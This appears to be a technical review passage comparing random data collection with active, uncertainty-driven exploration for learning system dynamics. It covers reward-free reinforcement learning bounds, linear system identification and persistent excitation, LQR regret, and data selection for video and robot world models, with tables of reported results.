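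Later algorithms reduced the power of H, partly by using the uncertainty itself as the exploration reward. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues improved the dependence on H by using a bonus of 1/n for a state and action visited n times, instead of the classical 1/√n. The error of an estimate from n visits has a variance proportional to 1/n, so this bonus in effect rewards variance instead of standard deviation. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to models built on features and sets the reward to the uncertainty estimate divided by H.

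### Smaller gaps when every state is easy to reach

The exponential examples don't mean that random collection usually does badly. Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes*, study the estimation of the table itself. They measure the error for each state and action as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and the true next-state probabilities. Apart from logarithms, they bound it by a constant times

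V/√n + S/n

where n is the number of visits and V measures how random the outcome is. V is zero if the outcome is certain.

The theorem for FW-MODEST assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. Under that assumption, a uniformly random policy tries each action in each state in a fixed share of its steps, so its error after n steps also falls at a rate of 1/√n, but the constants can be very different. If a random policy spends a millionth of its steps on some state-action pair and an active policy spends a hundredth, the active policy's error for that pair is about 100 times smaller after the same number of steps. Random collection would need 10,000 times as much data to match it.

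In tests on randomly generated systems, the difference was far smaller. The active method here is a heuristic that spreads visits widely but favors actions with random outcomes. Each row of the table is an average over ten systems, with 20 runs on each.

| States and actions | Steps | Average error, random | Average error, active | Largest error, random | Largest error, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
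| 5 and 5 | 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.127 | 0.100 |
| 10 and 10 | 20,000 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.115 |
| 20 and 10 | 40,000 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.163 | 0.134 |

If the error falls as 1/√n, random collection would need 1.2 to 1.6 times as many steps to match the error of active exploration. The connections between states in these systems are random, so it is unlikely that any state can be reached only by a long sequence of correct actions, and random actions reach nearly every state.

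Even coverage can also be inefficient. In a simulated wheel with five states and five actions per state, only one action in each state has a random outcome. The ideal allocation for large samples takes those actions on almost every step, because a few visits are enough to learn the others. With two million samples, its average error was 0.00051, compared with 0.00100 for a policy that spreads its visits as evenly as it can.

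Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that every policy reaches every state. They require only that, for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second. D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the best route. Their algorithm, GOSPRL, uses an optimistic model to plan a route to the nearest state that still needs data, and replans when it arrives. Collecting B samples takes about BD steps, plus a fixed number of steps for learning the routes, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the factor D.

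A learner that can measure anywhere needs one step per sample. One that must travel to the states it measures needs at most about D steps per sample if it explores well, but may need exponentially more if it acts at random. An example is a lock whose wrong actions send the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode. With 20 correct actions, D is 20. Reaching the end at random is like tossing 20 heads in a row, which takes 2,097,150 tosses on average.

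The researchers also tested GOSPRL against several baselines, including a uniformly random policy, on three small systems with 6, 24 and 43 states. The task was to collect ten samples of every state-action pair. GOSPRL did so consistently and sooner than its closest competitor, while the other methods struggled. The researchers plot the results over 30 runs but don't state a speed-up over random actions.

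### Systems that are hard for every learner

Better planning can't rescue every system where random inputs do badly. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, consider chains in which each state component drives the next one weakly. In one version, the input u drives only the last of n components:

xₙ′ = ρxₙ + ρu

xᵢ′ = ρxᵢ + ρxᵢ₊₁  for i from 2 to n − 1

x₁′ = ρx₁ + ρx₂ + w

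with ρ below 0.5. To learn how strongly x₂ affects x₁, the learner needs x₂ to move by a noticeable amount compared with the noise w. By the time a signal from the input has passed down the chain, little of it is left.

Their main theorem gives a class of linear systems in which any algorithm needs at least

4^(n−3) / (3ε²) · ln(1/δ)

observations to estimate the dynamics matrix to within ε with probability 1 − δ, for suitable values of ε and δ. At ten components, the first factor is about 5,500/ε², and at twenty it is 5.7 billion/ε². The words "any algorithm" can mislead here. The systems in the proof have no inputs at all, only noise, so the theorem compares ways of analyzing data and not ways of exploring. A remark extends the result to systems with inputs, but only for white noise, meaning inputs drawn independently at every step. Such inputs need either exponentially many samples or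 energy that grows exponentially with n.

A short calculation that isn't in the paper also covers planned inputs for this chain. The chain passes on slow signals best, so apart from start-up effects, a constant input moves x₂ at least as much as any other input of the same average power. A constant input of 1 moves xₙ by ρ/(1 − ρ), and each further link multiplies the signal by the same factor. With ρ = 0.4 the factor is two thirds, so in a chain of ten the constant input moves x₂ by 0.026, while white noise of the same power typically moves it by 0.008.

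The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of this signal, so the constant input needs about one-eleventh as much data as white noise. In a chain of twenty, it needs about one-sixteenth as much, but its own data requirement grows about 3,300-fold over the same increase in length. Active exploration reduces the data needed by a constant factor, but the requirement still grows exponentially with chain length for every learner with limited input power. The boundary example is different because inputs there can add up until the state crosses the boundary.

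These chains are hard to learn because they are long, not just because they have many components. Tsiamis and Pappas measure this length with the controllability index, the number of steps inputs and noise take to influence every component. They prove that, for systems far from being uncontrollable, the number of samples that least squares needs with white-noise inputs is at most a polynomial raised to the power of this index. In simulations of a related chain with random inputs, the number of samples needed appeared to grow exponentially with n when the input directly drove only the last component. It grew polynomially when inputs drove every second component, which gives an index of two. Random inputs can therefore be enough when the index is small.

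The same obstacle affects control. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) prove that for some systems with fewer inputs than state components, the amount of data needed to learn to stabilize the system grows exponentially with its dimension, as does the reward lost while learning to control it well.

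## When is random data collection nearly as good?

In many systems, every part of the dynamics affects the data wherever the system is. Random inputs then reduce the uncertainty at the same rate as planned ones, and planning can improve only the constant factor, by anything from nothing to more than a thousandfold depending on the system. Random inputs fail on the boundary example and the combination locks because part of the dynamics shows up only in states that they almost never reach.

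### Persistent excitation

Control engineers have a condition for data that are rich enough to identify a system, called persistent excitation. Take a linear system

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

with unknown matrices A and B, and stack the state and the input into one vector z = (x, u). Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, give the usual form of the condition: over a window of τ steps,

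E[ Σₜ (vᵀzₜ)² ] ≥ c  for every vector v of length 1

with some constant c above zero. The data have to move in every direction of the combined space of states and inputs. If they stay still in one direction, two models that differ only in that direction fit equally well.

Large inputs don't guarantee that the data will determine a model's parameters. In the system x′ = ax + bu with a = 0.5 and b = 1, holding the input u at 1 makes the state x settle at 2. Every transition then gives the same equation, 2a + b = 2, which a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 also satisfy. If the learner instead draws each input independently with variance 1, the state's variance settles at 1.33 and the state is independent of the current input. Every nonzero linear combination of the two then varies, so the data can determine both a and b.

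For a linear model, the variance at an input z is about σ²zᵀG⁻¹z, where G is the sum of zzᵀ over all the data. It is at most σ²‖z‖² divided by the smallest eigenvalue of G. Under persistent excitation, that eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of steps T, so the variance falls as 1/T at every z, even in states the system has never visited. In a stable system with limited input power, no strategy can make the variance fall faster than 1/T, because G can't grow faster than T, so planning can only make the smallest eigenvalue grow by more per step.

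### What planning adds in a linear system

Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gave the first finite-time guarantees for choosing inputs actively in such systems. They assume that B is known and that the system settles down when left alone, and they cap the average power of the inputs. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. It applies random inputs for an initial period, 100 steps by default, and estimates A by least squares.
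2. It uses the estimate to design a periodic input, made of sine waves, that should make the smallest eigenvalue of Σxxᵀ as large as possible.
3. It applies this input with some random noise on top, refits A to all the data, and designs a new input. Each period is three times as long as the one before.

After T steps, the error in A is at most σ√(d/(Tλ)), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of state components, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ under the best possible input. The same kind of bound holds for random inputs, but with a smaller λ, and the number of steps needed to reach a given error is inversely proportional to λ.

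A planned input can raise λ through its timing. Consider a mode, a state component that has its own input and is multiplied by r at each step, where 0 < r < 1. If the learner holds the input at 1, its effects add up and the mode approaches 1/(1 − r), so its mean square approaches 1/(1 − r)². Independent random inputs of the same power partly cancel, so the mean square approaches only 1/(1 − r²). For r = 0.9, the mean square is 100 with the constant input and 5.3 with random inputs.

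A planned input can also raise λ by sending more power to the modes that are hard to move. The table shows both effects for ten separate modes and a total input power of 1. It uses the formulas of Wagenmaker and Jamieson and ignores the system's own noise. Each entry is the mean square of the mode that moves least. "Equal noise" has the same strength in every direction, and "tuned noise" has the best strength for each direction. The planned inputs change slowly, and differently in each mode, so that the modes don't move together.

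| Shrinkage of the ten modes | Equal noise | Tuned noise | Planned inputs | Data needed with equal noise, relative to planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.5 times |
| All 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 10 | 19 times |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 11 times |

Wagenmaker and Jamieson prove that for d modes with shrinkage 1 − 1/d, even the best-tuned noise needs on the order of d times as much data as planned inputs. The second row shows this case for d = 10.

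Much of the penalty in this theorem comes from using noise that is independent from step to step. A random input with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring steps gives a mode with r = 0.9 a mean square of 91. This achieves a 17-fold gain, compared with the full 19-fold gain, without any model.

Random data collection can also waste input energy on parts of the system that are easy to learn. Wagenmaker and Jamieson consider a system made of blocks that the learner knows are separate. Suppose nine blocks each need 1 unit of input energy to reach a given accuracy, and a tenth needs 100. A planner uses 109 units in total. Noise spread equally across the blocks uses 1,000, because the tenth block gets only a tenth of the energy. If all ten blocks are equally hard to learn, the two totals are the same.

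In simulations with four to six state components, their algorithm had a far lower error than either equal or tuned noise and came close to a planner that knew A. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give a ratio. The gain grew with the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of A, and was almost zero at a spectral radius of 0.2, consistent with the first row of the table. Planning also helped much less when a chain of four components had only one input, though going beyond two inputs made little difference.

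The guarantee is weaker than the simulated results. It applies only once the run is long enough for the estimate of A to produce nearly optimal inputs. When one mode is much slower than the fastest, the required length can grow like the fourth power of the ratio between their settling times. For modes of 0.99 and 0.5, that ratio is 50, so the run could need 6.25 million steps, ignoring constants. The theorem takes longest to apply in slow systems, where planning helps most. The simulated learners improved much sooner. They planned greedily with the current estimate, which is simpler than the cautious procedure in the proof.

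### The best possible noise

Designing the periodic inputs is a hard optimization problem with many local optima. Ito and Proutiere (2026), in *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, restrict the learner to centred inputs, which average zero at every step given the history so far. Then only the strength of the noise in each direction matters, and the best strengths can be found by solving a semidefinite program, which standard software does efficiently.

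The learner applies equal noise for an initial period, estimates A, solves the program as if the estimate were correct, and then uses the noise that the solution gives for the rest of the run. The best length for this period is proportional to the total number of steps to the power 2/3, so it becomes a negligible share of a long run.

Ito and Proutiere prove an upper bound on the data their method needs and a lower bound for every method with centred inputs. Both grow in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, and to the number of state components plus ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. They also depend on the system in the same way, except that the lower bound is smaller by a factor of 1 + ‖B‖²ū, where ū is the input power in units of the system's noise. This factor is 101 in their simulation, so the bounds match in how the data requirement scales but don't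 determine its size. The upper bound also assumes that the learner can reset the state to zero after the initial period.

The simulation used a chain of four components with an input on each, a kind of system in which good input design helps a lot. The learner used equal noise on all inputs for the first 850 of 25,000 steps. Its error, averaged over 300 runs, then quickly approached that of a learner given the best noise from the start, and nearly matched it by the end.

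Centred inputs can't use timing, because a slowly changing input has a predictable average. Ito and Proutiere therefore aim for the results in the "tuned noise" column of the table, which in the second row are no better than those for equal noise.

### When the learner knows where its uncertainty lies

Sometimes the learner only needs to find out which of several possible systems is the real one, as when a maintenance engineer wants to know which of several faults a machine has. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues use this setting to work out how much the best possible input could improve on random inputs.

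They measure how well an input separates the true system from a wrong candidate by the squared difference between the two systems' predictions, in units of the noise variance and summed over the run. If U is the vector of all inputs in the run, the expected separation is

UᵀWU + (a part due to the system's own noise)

The matrix W depends on the two systems and the length of the run. To identify the right system with probability 1 − δ, any algorithm needs a separation of at least 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)), which is 4.24 for 95% confidence.

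With only one wrong candidate, the best input puts all its energy along the eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue. At average power γ² over T steps, this contributes γ²T times that eigenvalue. Noise of the same power spread equally over all directions contributes γ²T times the mean eigenvalue. Planning can therefore gain, through the inputs, at most a factor equal to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean.

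The paper's example has two state components and one input. The input sets the second component, which then affects the first with a coefficient of either 0.1 or 0.2. The two candidate models' predictions differ by 0.1 times the second component, so an input u adds (0.1u)² = 0.01u² to the separation, whatever its sign or timing. All eigenvalues of W therefore equal 0.01, so the ratio is 1 and random inputs are as good as any others.

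If the system also has d other components, each with its own input, whose dynamics the learner already knows, the planner puts all its power into the first input. Equal noise sends only 1/(d + 1) of its power there, so the ratio rises to d + 1. The system's own noise reduces this ratio because it also moves the second component, without using input power. The table gives the minimum number of steps for 95% confidence that follows from their bounds, with an input power of 1 and nine extra components.

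| Standard deviation of the system's noise | Planned inputs | Random inputs, no extra components | Random inputs, nine extra components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 39 |
| 1 | 212 | 212 | 385 |

With little noise, planning saves a factor of 9, close to the theoretical 10. When the noise is as strong as the input, it saves a factor of only 1.8.

The gain in this example comes from prior knowledge. If the learner also had to identify the nine extra components, it would have to excite them and would lose much of its advantage. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues therefore weaken the persistent excitation condition, requiring only that the inputs separate the true system from the other candidates on the list.

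A real learner doesn't know which candidate is true, so it can't compute the best input. Their algorithm draws a candidate at random, favoring those with small prediction errors so far, and designs the next inputs as if that candidate were true. It can also mix in some random noise. In their guarantee, an input designed for the wrong candidate counts for nothing, so planning beats equal noise if

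(1 − p) × largest eigenvalue > mean eigenvalue

where p is the probability of having drawn a wrong candidate. If the eigenvalue ratio is 10, planning is worthwhile even when p is almost 0.9. If the ratio is 1.2, p has to be below about 0.17. When there is little to gain, the learner therefore needs a fairly good model before planning pays.

They ran two simulations, 100 times each, on the same true system, which had three state components and two inputs. Both tracked the probability that the learner assigned to the true system. In the first, the learner had four candidate systems, which differed in which state component drove the first component and in how slowly the third decayed. After 75 steps in five rounds, random inputs did significantly worse than every planned alternative. One of those alternatives, Wagenmaker and Jamieson's design, spreads its effort over all of A. It was given the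 true system but still did worse than the design tailored to the four candidates.

In the second simulation, the wrong candidates were 20 systems drawn at random around the true one. Random inputs still did worse than the new algorithm, but by much less, and they did about as well as Wagenmaker and Jamieson's design. Random differences between candidates point in all directions, so an input that excites every direction is close to the best.

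In both simulations, the algorithm without added random noise worked as well as a version that knew the true model. Inputs designed for a wrong candidate model were evidently still informative, so the guarantee understates how useful early planning is.

### Smooth nonlinear systems

Mania and colleagues' boundary example shows that independent random inputs can fail on systems that are linear in a known list of features. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, prove that such failures can't happen for a large class of features. Under three conditions, the least-squares error with random inputs falls as 1/√T, the same rate as in linear systems:

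- Every feature is real-analytic, which means that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify, and so do their sums and products.
- The inputs and the noise are bounded, average zero, vary in every direction, and are independent from step to step. They also can't be confined to a set of zero volume, such as a finite list of values.
- Bounded inputs and noise keep the state bounded. If the system is unstable on its own, a known controller can stabilize it, and the learner adds its random inputs to the controller's.

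The pendulum meets the first condition. So do a drone, whose features are polynomials, and a neural network with smooth GELU units if the learner adapts only the last layer.

The proof uses the fact that a real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. A combination of features that is not zero everywhere therefore can't be zero throughout a region. Noise and random inputs spread the next state and input over such a region, so the combination has a good chance of being clearly different from zero. Musavi and colleagues use this to show that there are positive constants s and p such that, from any state and for any direction in feature space, the next feature vector has a component of at least s in that direction with probability at least p. This implies persistent excitation with high probability.

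In the boundary example, by contrast, the feature that multiplies A₂ is exactly zero until the state crosses the boundary.

### The same rate with very different constants

The theorem proves that s and p exist but gives no formula for them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(s²p²), so lowering both constants from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000. The error falls as 1/√T in both cases.

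A small made-up system shows how large the difference between random and planned inputs can be. Let

x′ = 0.9x + a(x/10)ᵐ + u + w

with little noise. The learner knows everything except a, whose true value is close to zero. One learner draws each input uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the other holds the input at 1, which uses the same average power. The held input takes the state to about 10, where the unknown feature equals 1. The squared error in a is inversely proportional to the feature's mean square, which gives these data requirements:

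| Power m in the unknown feature | Mean square of the feature, random inputs | Data needed with random inputs, relative to the held input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 19 times |
| 2 | 0.0080 | 130 times |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 520 times |
| 4 | 0.00063 | 1,600 times |

All four systems have real-analytic features, and random inputs are enough to learn all of them at the optimal rate. The first is the earlier mode with shrinkage 0.9. In the other three, the unknown effect is strong only far from rest, and independent random inputs rarely take the state that far. For these three, a log-log plot of error against steps would show parallel lines, with the line for random data collection far above the one for active exploration.

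### Where smoothness is not enough

A function can be smooth without being real-analytic. The standard example, f(x) = exp(−1/x²) for positive x and zero otherwise, has derivatives of every order and is still exactly zero on half the line. Musavi and colleagues build a system from it:

x′ = a·f(x − 4) + bu + w

with u uniform between −2 and 2 and w uniform between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the state never exceeds 3, so f(x − 4) is always zero and the data never reveal a.

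The example proves that smoothness alone doesn't make random inputs sufficient, but active exploration wouldn't do better here. With the same limits on the input, no policy can take the state above 3 either. The value of a makes no difference anywhere in the reachable set, so by the standard used for OPAX there is nothing left to learn.

Musavi and colleagues also describe a version with Gaussian inputs and noise, in which the informative region starts where an n-dimensional state has length n. They show that the chance of entering it falls at least exponentially with n. In ten dimensions, the chance is about 3 in 10 million per step. Planning could help here, but only if the limit on inputs applies to their average power and not to each input separately. The learner could then apply one input of length 11 every 13 steps and none in between. This would use slightly less power on average than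 the random inputs, and the learner would enter the region nearly every time it applied the input.

Two more counterexamples concern the second condition. If a feature is sin(u) and the random inputs take only the values −π and π, the feature is always zero and the learner can't estimate its coefficient. The same happens with a feature sin(x) if the noise keeps the state at ±π. The learner can fix the first problem by drawing inputs from a continuous range.

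### A comparison on the pendulum

Musavi and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated pendulum with two unknown physical parameters and a drone with seven. With random inputs, the least-squares error closely followed the 1/√T rate on both systems. On the pendulum, they also compared random inputs with the active method of Mania and colleagues, counting the steps each needed to bring the error below one ten-thousandth of the size of the true parameters, averaged over five runs. Each step was 0.01 seconds of simulated time.

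| Method | Inputs | Steps needed | Time on a real pendulum | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Random | 160,000 | 27 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Mania and colleagues' method | Planned | 41,000 | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Set membership | Random | 3,500 | 35 seconds | 187 seconds |

Planning cut the data needed by a factor of about 4, which corresponds to halving the error for the same amount of data. The step counts varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 70,000 for random inputs and 28,000 for planned ones, so the true factor could be quite different.

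The third method kept the random inputs but analyzed the data with set membership, which reduced the data needed by a factor of 46. Set membership assumes a known bound on the noise and keeps only the parameter values that could have produced all the observations within that bound. If the noise often comes close to the bound, the remaining set shrinks roughly as 1/T, faster than the least-squares error. The stopping rule was even stricter for this method, because the whole set had to be narrower than the threshold. If the assumed bound is too low, the method may discard the true parameters. The experiment didn't combine planned inputs with set membership, so it doesn't show whether the two reductions multiply.

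### Learning while controlling

The learners described so far only explore. Often a system has to perform a task while the learner is still identifying it, and exploration then worsens its performance. The standard problem of this kind is the linear-quadratic regulator, in which the dynamics are linear with unknown A and B, and the controller incurs a cost that is quadratic in the state and the input. Regret is the extra cost compared with a controller that knows A and B.

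Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that the best achievable regret after T steps is of the order

√(d_u² d_x T)

apart from logarithms, where d_u and d_x are the numbers of inputs and state components. A very simple method achieves it. The learner estimates A and B, applies the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact, and adds random noise to its inputs. The lower bound covers every algorithm, so a cleverer exploration strategy can't improve the growth with T or with either dimension. It also refutes a conjecture that regret could grow as slowly as a power of ln T.

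A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Noise of variance q raises the cost by about q per step. After t steps, the squared error in the estimates is about 1/(qt), and the extra cost of a slightly wrong controller is proportional to that squared error. Ignoring constants, the total extra cost per step is q + 1/(qt), which is smallest at q = 1/√t, where it equals 2/√t. Summing over T steps gives about 4√T.

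For this problem, *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2020) presents an efficient optimistic planning algorithm whose regret also grows as √T.

These results describe growth with T and the dimensions, but the constants still depend on the system. The chains of Tsiamis and colleagues are also linear, and their regret grows exponentially with the dimension. Low regret is also not the same as low uncertainty. In the calculation above, the learner reduces its noise over time, so the squared error falls only as 1/√T. With constant noise, the error would fall as 1/T, but the noise would add regret at every step.

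## Does active collection help video and robot world models?

OPAX refits a small ensemble after every episode and scores possible trajectories with the ensemble's uncertainty. This takes a great deal of compute when the dynamics model is a large network that predicts video. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on about 20 million frames from 200 simulated control tasks. An exact Gaussian process on that dataset would need a matrix Kₙ with 400 trillion entries. Training the part of the network that predicts the next frame took 24 GPU-days, so training an ensemble of five would take 120, and all five networks would need updating whenever new data arrived. Another limitation, which Khan and Šiljak point out, is that an ensemble that predicts a whole rollout from its first frame can't detect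 a change that happens midway.

Large world models also tend to make convincing predictions that ignore the robot's commanded action. If every robot in the training data that reached for a cup went on to lift it, a network can predict a lifted cup without using the command. The predicted video looks convincing but is wrong for any robot that does something else. Hansen and Wang call such predictions hallucinations and attribute them mainly to gaps in the training data. Several groups have tried to fill those gaps, using different signals to decide which data to collect.

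### Signals from a single network

Hansen and Wang's network compresses each frame into a code, predicts the next code from the action, and decodes the result into an image. Their main signal decodes the predicted code ẑ and encodes the image again:

residual = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

This round trip leaves the code for a familiar scene almost unchanged but alters the code for an unfamiliar scene more. A second signal is how much a prediction shifts during the last steps of generating it, and a third is how much predictions differ when the network starts from different random noise. All three signals are larger in busy scenes, so they are divided by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with the quality of the predicted video was about 0.8 in absolute value.

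All three can be computed with one network before the agent acts, but none measures disagreement between plausible models. To collect data, the agent simulates candidate action sequences 32 steps ahead, follows the one with the largest residual for 16 steps, and plans again. On ten tasks the model had never seen, the researchers gathered 50 episodes per task this way and another 50 with each of several other methods. They then fine-tuned the model on each dataset and used it to plan the tasks. The table compares the predicted video with a baseline that repeats the last frame, and gives the planning score on a scale from 0 to 1.

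| Data added | Video quality relative to the baseline (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Largest residual | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Active exploration gave a higher planning score than random collection, achieving a little over half of the improvement that expert data gave. The gap in video quality was small, at 0.34 dB, or about 8% less squared error. Each planning score averages only three episodes per task, so the ranking is less certain than the decimals suggest.

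Planning was worse with random data than with no new data, even though the random data improved the predicted video by 15 dB. Hansen and Wang don't isolate the cause. The planner also relies on the model's reward predictions, and random episodes probably contain few rewards, so fine-tuning may have led the model to predict low rewards for most actions. If so, part of the planning gap between the methods comes from reward prediction rather than dynamics.

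Some gaps in the model's accuracy can be reduced without new data. The researchers also continued training on the original dataset but sampled equally from each task instead of in proportion to its number of frames. This improved predicted video on the training tasks by 0.88 dB.

### Variance while searching for a hidden goal

Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, also use the variation among one network's predictions, but to plan a task and not to gather training data. A robot in a simulated kitchen has to drive to a fridge that may be out of sight. For each candidate sequence of actions, the network starts from ten samples of random noise and predicts ten futures. The planner minimizes

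distance from the predicted futures to the goal − β × variance among the futures

so a larger β sends the robot towards places where it can't tell what it will see.

When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the robot succeeded in 5 of 6 episodes with the bonus and 1 of 6 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. When the fridge was almost fully visible, the robot succeeded in 19 of 22 episodes with the bonus and 21 of 22 without it. In a test over four starting distances, with 60 episodes per method, the success rate was 45% for a deterministic predictor, 72% for the new predictor without the bonus, and 80% for the new predictor with it. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting several futures rather than from the bonus for seeking out uncertain ones.

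Feng and colleagues connect this variance to expected information gain, but their formula doesn't separate ignorance from noise. They compare random seeds, whereas MAX compares plausible models. A seed completely determines the predicted future, so they drop the term that subtracts the noise, which leaves the whole entropy. The variance suits the fridge problem because looking around resolves the doubt. But as a guide to which data would improve the dynamics model, it is open to the same objection as the entropy reward in Caron and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment.

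### Ranking transitions by their likely error

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, object more generally to using a model's own uncertainty. They argue that such estimates are reliable in well-explored regions, where more data are redundant, and unreliable in the regions where the learner needs them. Their alternative checks the dynamics model against two other networks:

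1. A network trained on video without action labels proposes several plausible future states.
2. An inverse model, which takes two states and infers the action that connects them, finds an action for each proposal.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each action. The learner tries the action whose predicted result is furthest from the proposal.

Suppose a gripper is next to a cube. The video network generates a future in which the cube is lifted, and the inverse model infers that the gripper should close and rise. If the dynamics model predicts that the gripper will rise without the cube, the action is worth trying because the two predictions disagree. The inverse model is easier to learn than the dynamics model because it needs only the parts of the scene that the action affects.

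The first tests use MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds where an agent moves around and handles keys, balls and boxes. Each method starts with 200 labelled transitions and picks 100 more per round. Random selection seldom picked the rare transitions in which the agent handles an object. An uncertainty baseline, for which Liu and colleagues cite Plan2Explore, improved slowly at first. The new method's prediction error was close to that of an oracle that picks the transitions with the largest true errors. These results come from the second of three rounds, which the researchers chose because it showed the clearest differences.

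Plotted against the true prediction errors, the uncertainty scores were widely scattered and often ranked easy transitions above hard ones, while the new method's scores followed the errors closely.

Selecting data by uncertainty did better in six simulated robot tasks, such as lifting a can or poking a cube. With 200 training samples, it gave 11% to 19% lower error on every task than a baseline labelled RND. Liu and colleagues don't define RND, which could mean random selection or random network distillation, a novelty bonus. Their own method's error was 11% to 21% lower than that of uncertainty selection. Evidently, a signal that ranks individual transitions badly can still pick a better batch than some alternatives.

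In both sets of tests, the methods chose from recordings that other policies had already made, so the agent didn't have to steer itself to an informative state. The random baseline chose randomly among purposeful movements, which is a stronger baseline than random torques.

### Looking for actions whose effects are missing from the data

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, use a reward that does not depend on the dynamics model. They start with how much the actions in a dataset help predict the next state. Suppose a robot can push a block left or right, with clearly different results. If both pushes are equally common, knowing the action gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the next state. If an expert pushes right 99 times out of 100, knowing the action gives only 0.056 nats, so if a network ignores the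 action, its training loss is only slightly higher.

Bateman and colleagues prove that this quantity limits how much seeing the action can improve a model's predictions. They evaluate the model and the limit on the same states and under the same policy, so the theorem doesn't prove that a model trained on expert data must fail when a different policy tries other actions. That would also require the network to extrapolate poorly, which has to be tested by experiment.

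Their algorithm, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), gives each transition from state s to s′ under action a the reward

r = ln q(a | s, s′) − ln β(a | s) + ln ρ(s) − ln d(s)

where

- β(a | s) is how often the data so far contain action a in state s
- q(a | s, s′) is the probability of a once the next state is known
- d(s) is how often the data contain state s
- ρ(s) is how much the researchers want state s covered, which they set to be equal everywhere

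In the block example, the outcome fully reveals the push, so q is 1. The first two terms add up to ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 for the rare push to the left and 0.01 for the common push to the right. For an action with no visible effect, their sum is zero on average.

AIM's reward is closer to counting visits than to estimating epistemic uncertainty. No term involves the dynamics model, its error or the spread among plausible models, so a transition that the model already predicts perfectly can still earn a high reward. If the outcome always reveals the action, the reward equals a constant minus the logarithm of the share of the data with that state and action, so it is highest for the pairs tried least. In a system with finitely many states, uncertainty would also send the agent to those pairs.

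Separate networks estimate q, β and d. AIM then trains a policy on the recorded data to favor high-reward actions while staying close to existing behavior. The policy collects 100 episodes, and the researchers refit the reward before the next round.

### What the extra episodes achieved

Bateman and colleagues trained 73 world models to compare AIM with other ways of adding a few hundred episodes to about 3,000 expert demonstrations. The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Models for the same environment had the same architecture and training schedule.

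One environment was Four Rooms, a small deterministic grid world in which the researchers could test every state and action. Uniformly random actions gave the best model when episodes also started from random states, but did much worse when every episode started from the same state. The advantage came mostly from the random starts, which in effect let the learner measure almost anywhere. Salgia and colleagues' theorem covers a similar situation, in which random sampling does nearly as well as careful selection. As AIM gathered more data, its performance approached that of random collection with random starts.

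The other environment was Push-T, in which a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block and the model predicts images. The main measure of controllability was recall for the tip of the arm, which is the share of the pixels showing the tip that the prediction gets right. With 500 AIM episodes added to the 3,000 demonstrations, the model matched one trained on 300,000 expert episodes, about 85 times as many, when predicting ten frames of a weak imitation policy.

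The saving in data depends heavily on the comparison, because more expert data barely helped. In a longer test of 33 frames, using 100 times as much expert data raised recall for the tip only from 0.267 to 0.275, while 500 AIM episodes raised it to 0.485. Any data that showed the effects of unusual actions would look efficient next to expert data, which rarely shows them.

The next table gives joint recall, which uses the lower of the arm-tip and block scores for each transition. "Recovery" data come from a policy that switches between the expert and a random walk. ICM, the prediction-error method, rewards the agent for transitions that a separate forward model predicts badly.

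| Training data | Weak imitation policy | Imitation mixed with failures | Policy that pushes the block away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.203 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| Plus 500 by prediction error | 0.186 | 0.383 | 0.158 |
| Plus 500 recovery | 0.215 | 0.406 | 0.169 |
| Plus 500 by AIM | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.165 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 recovery episodes, no expert set | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.226 |

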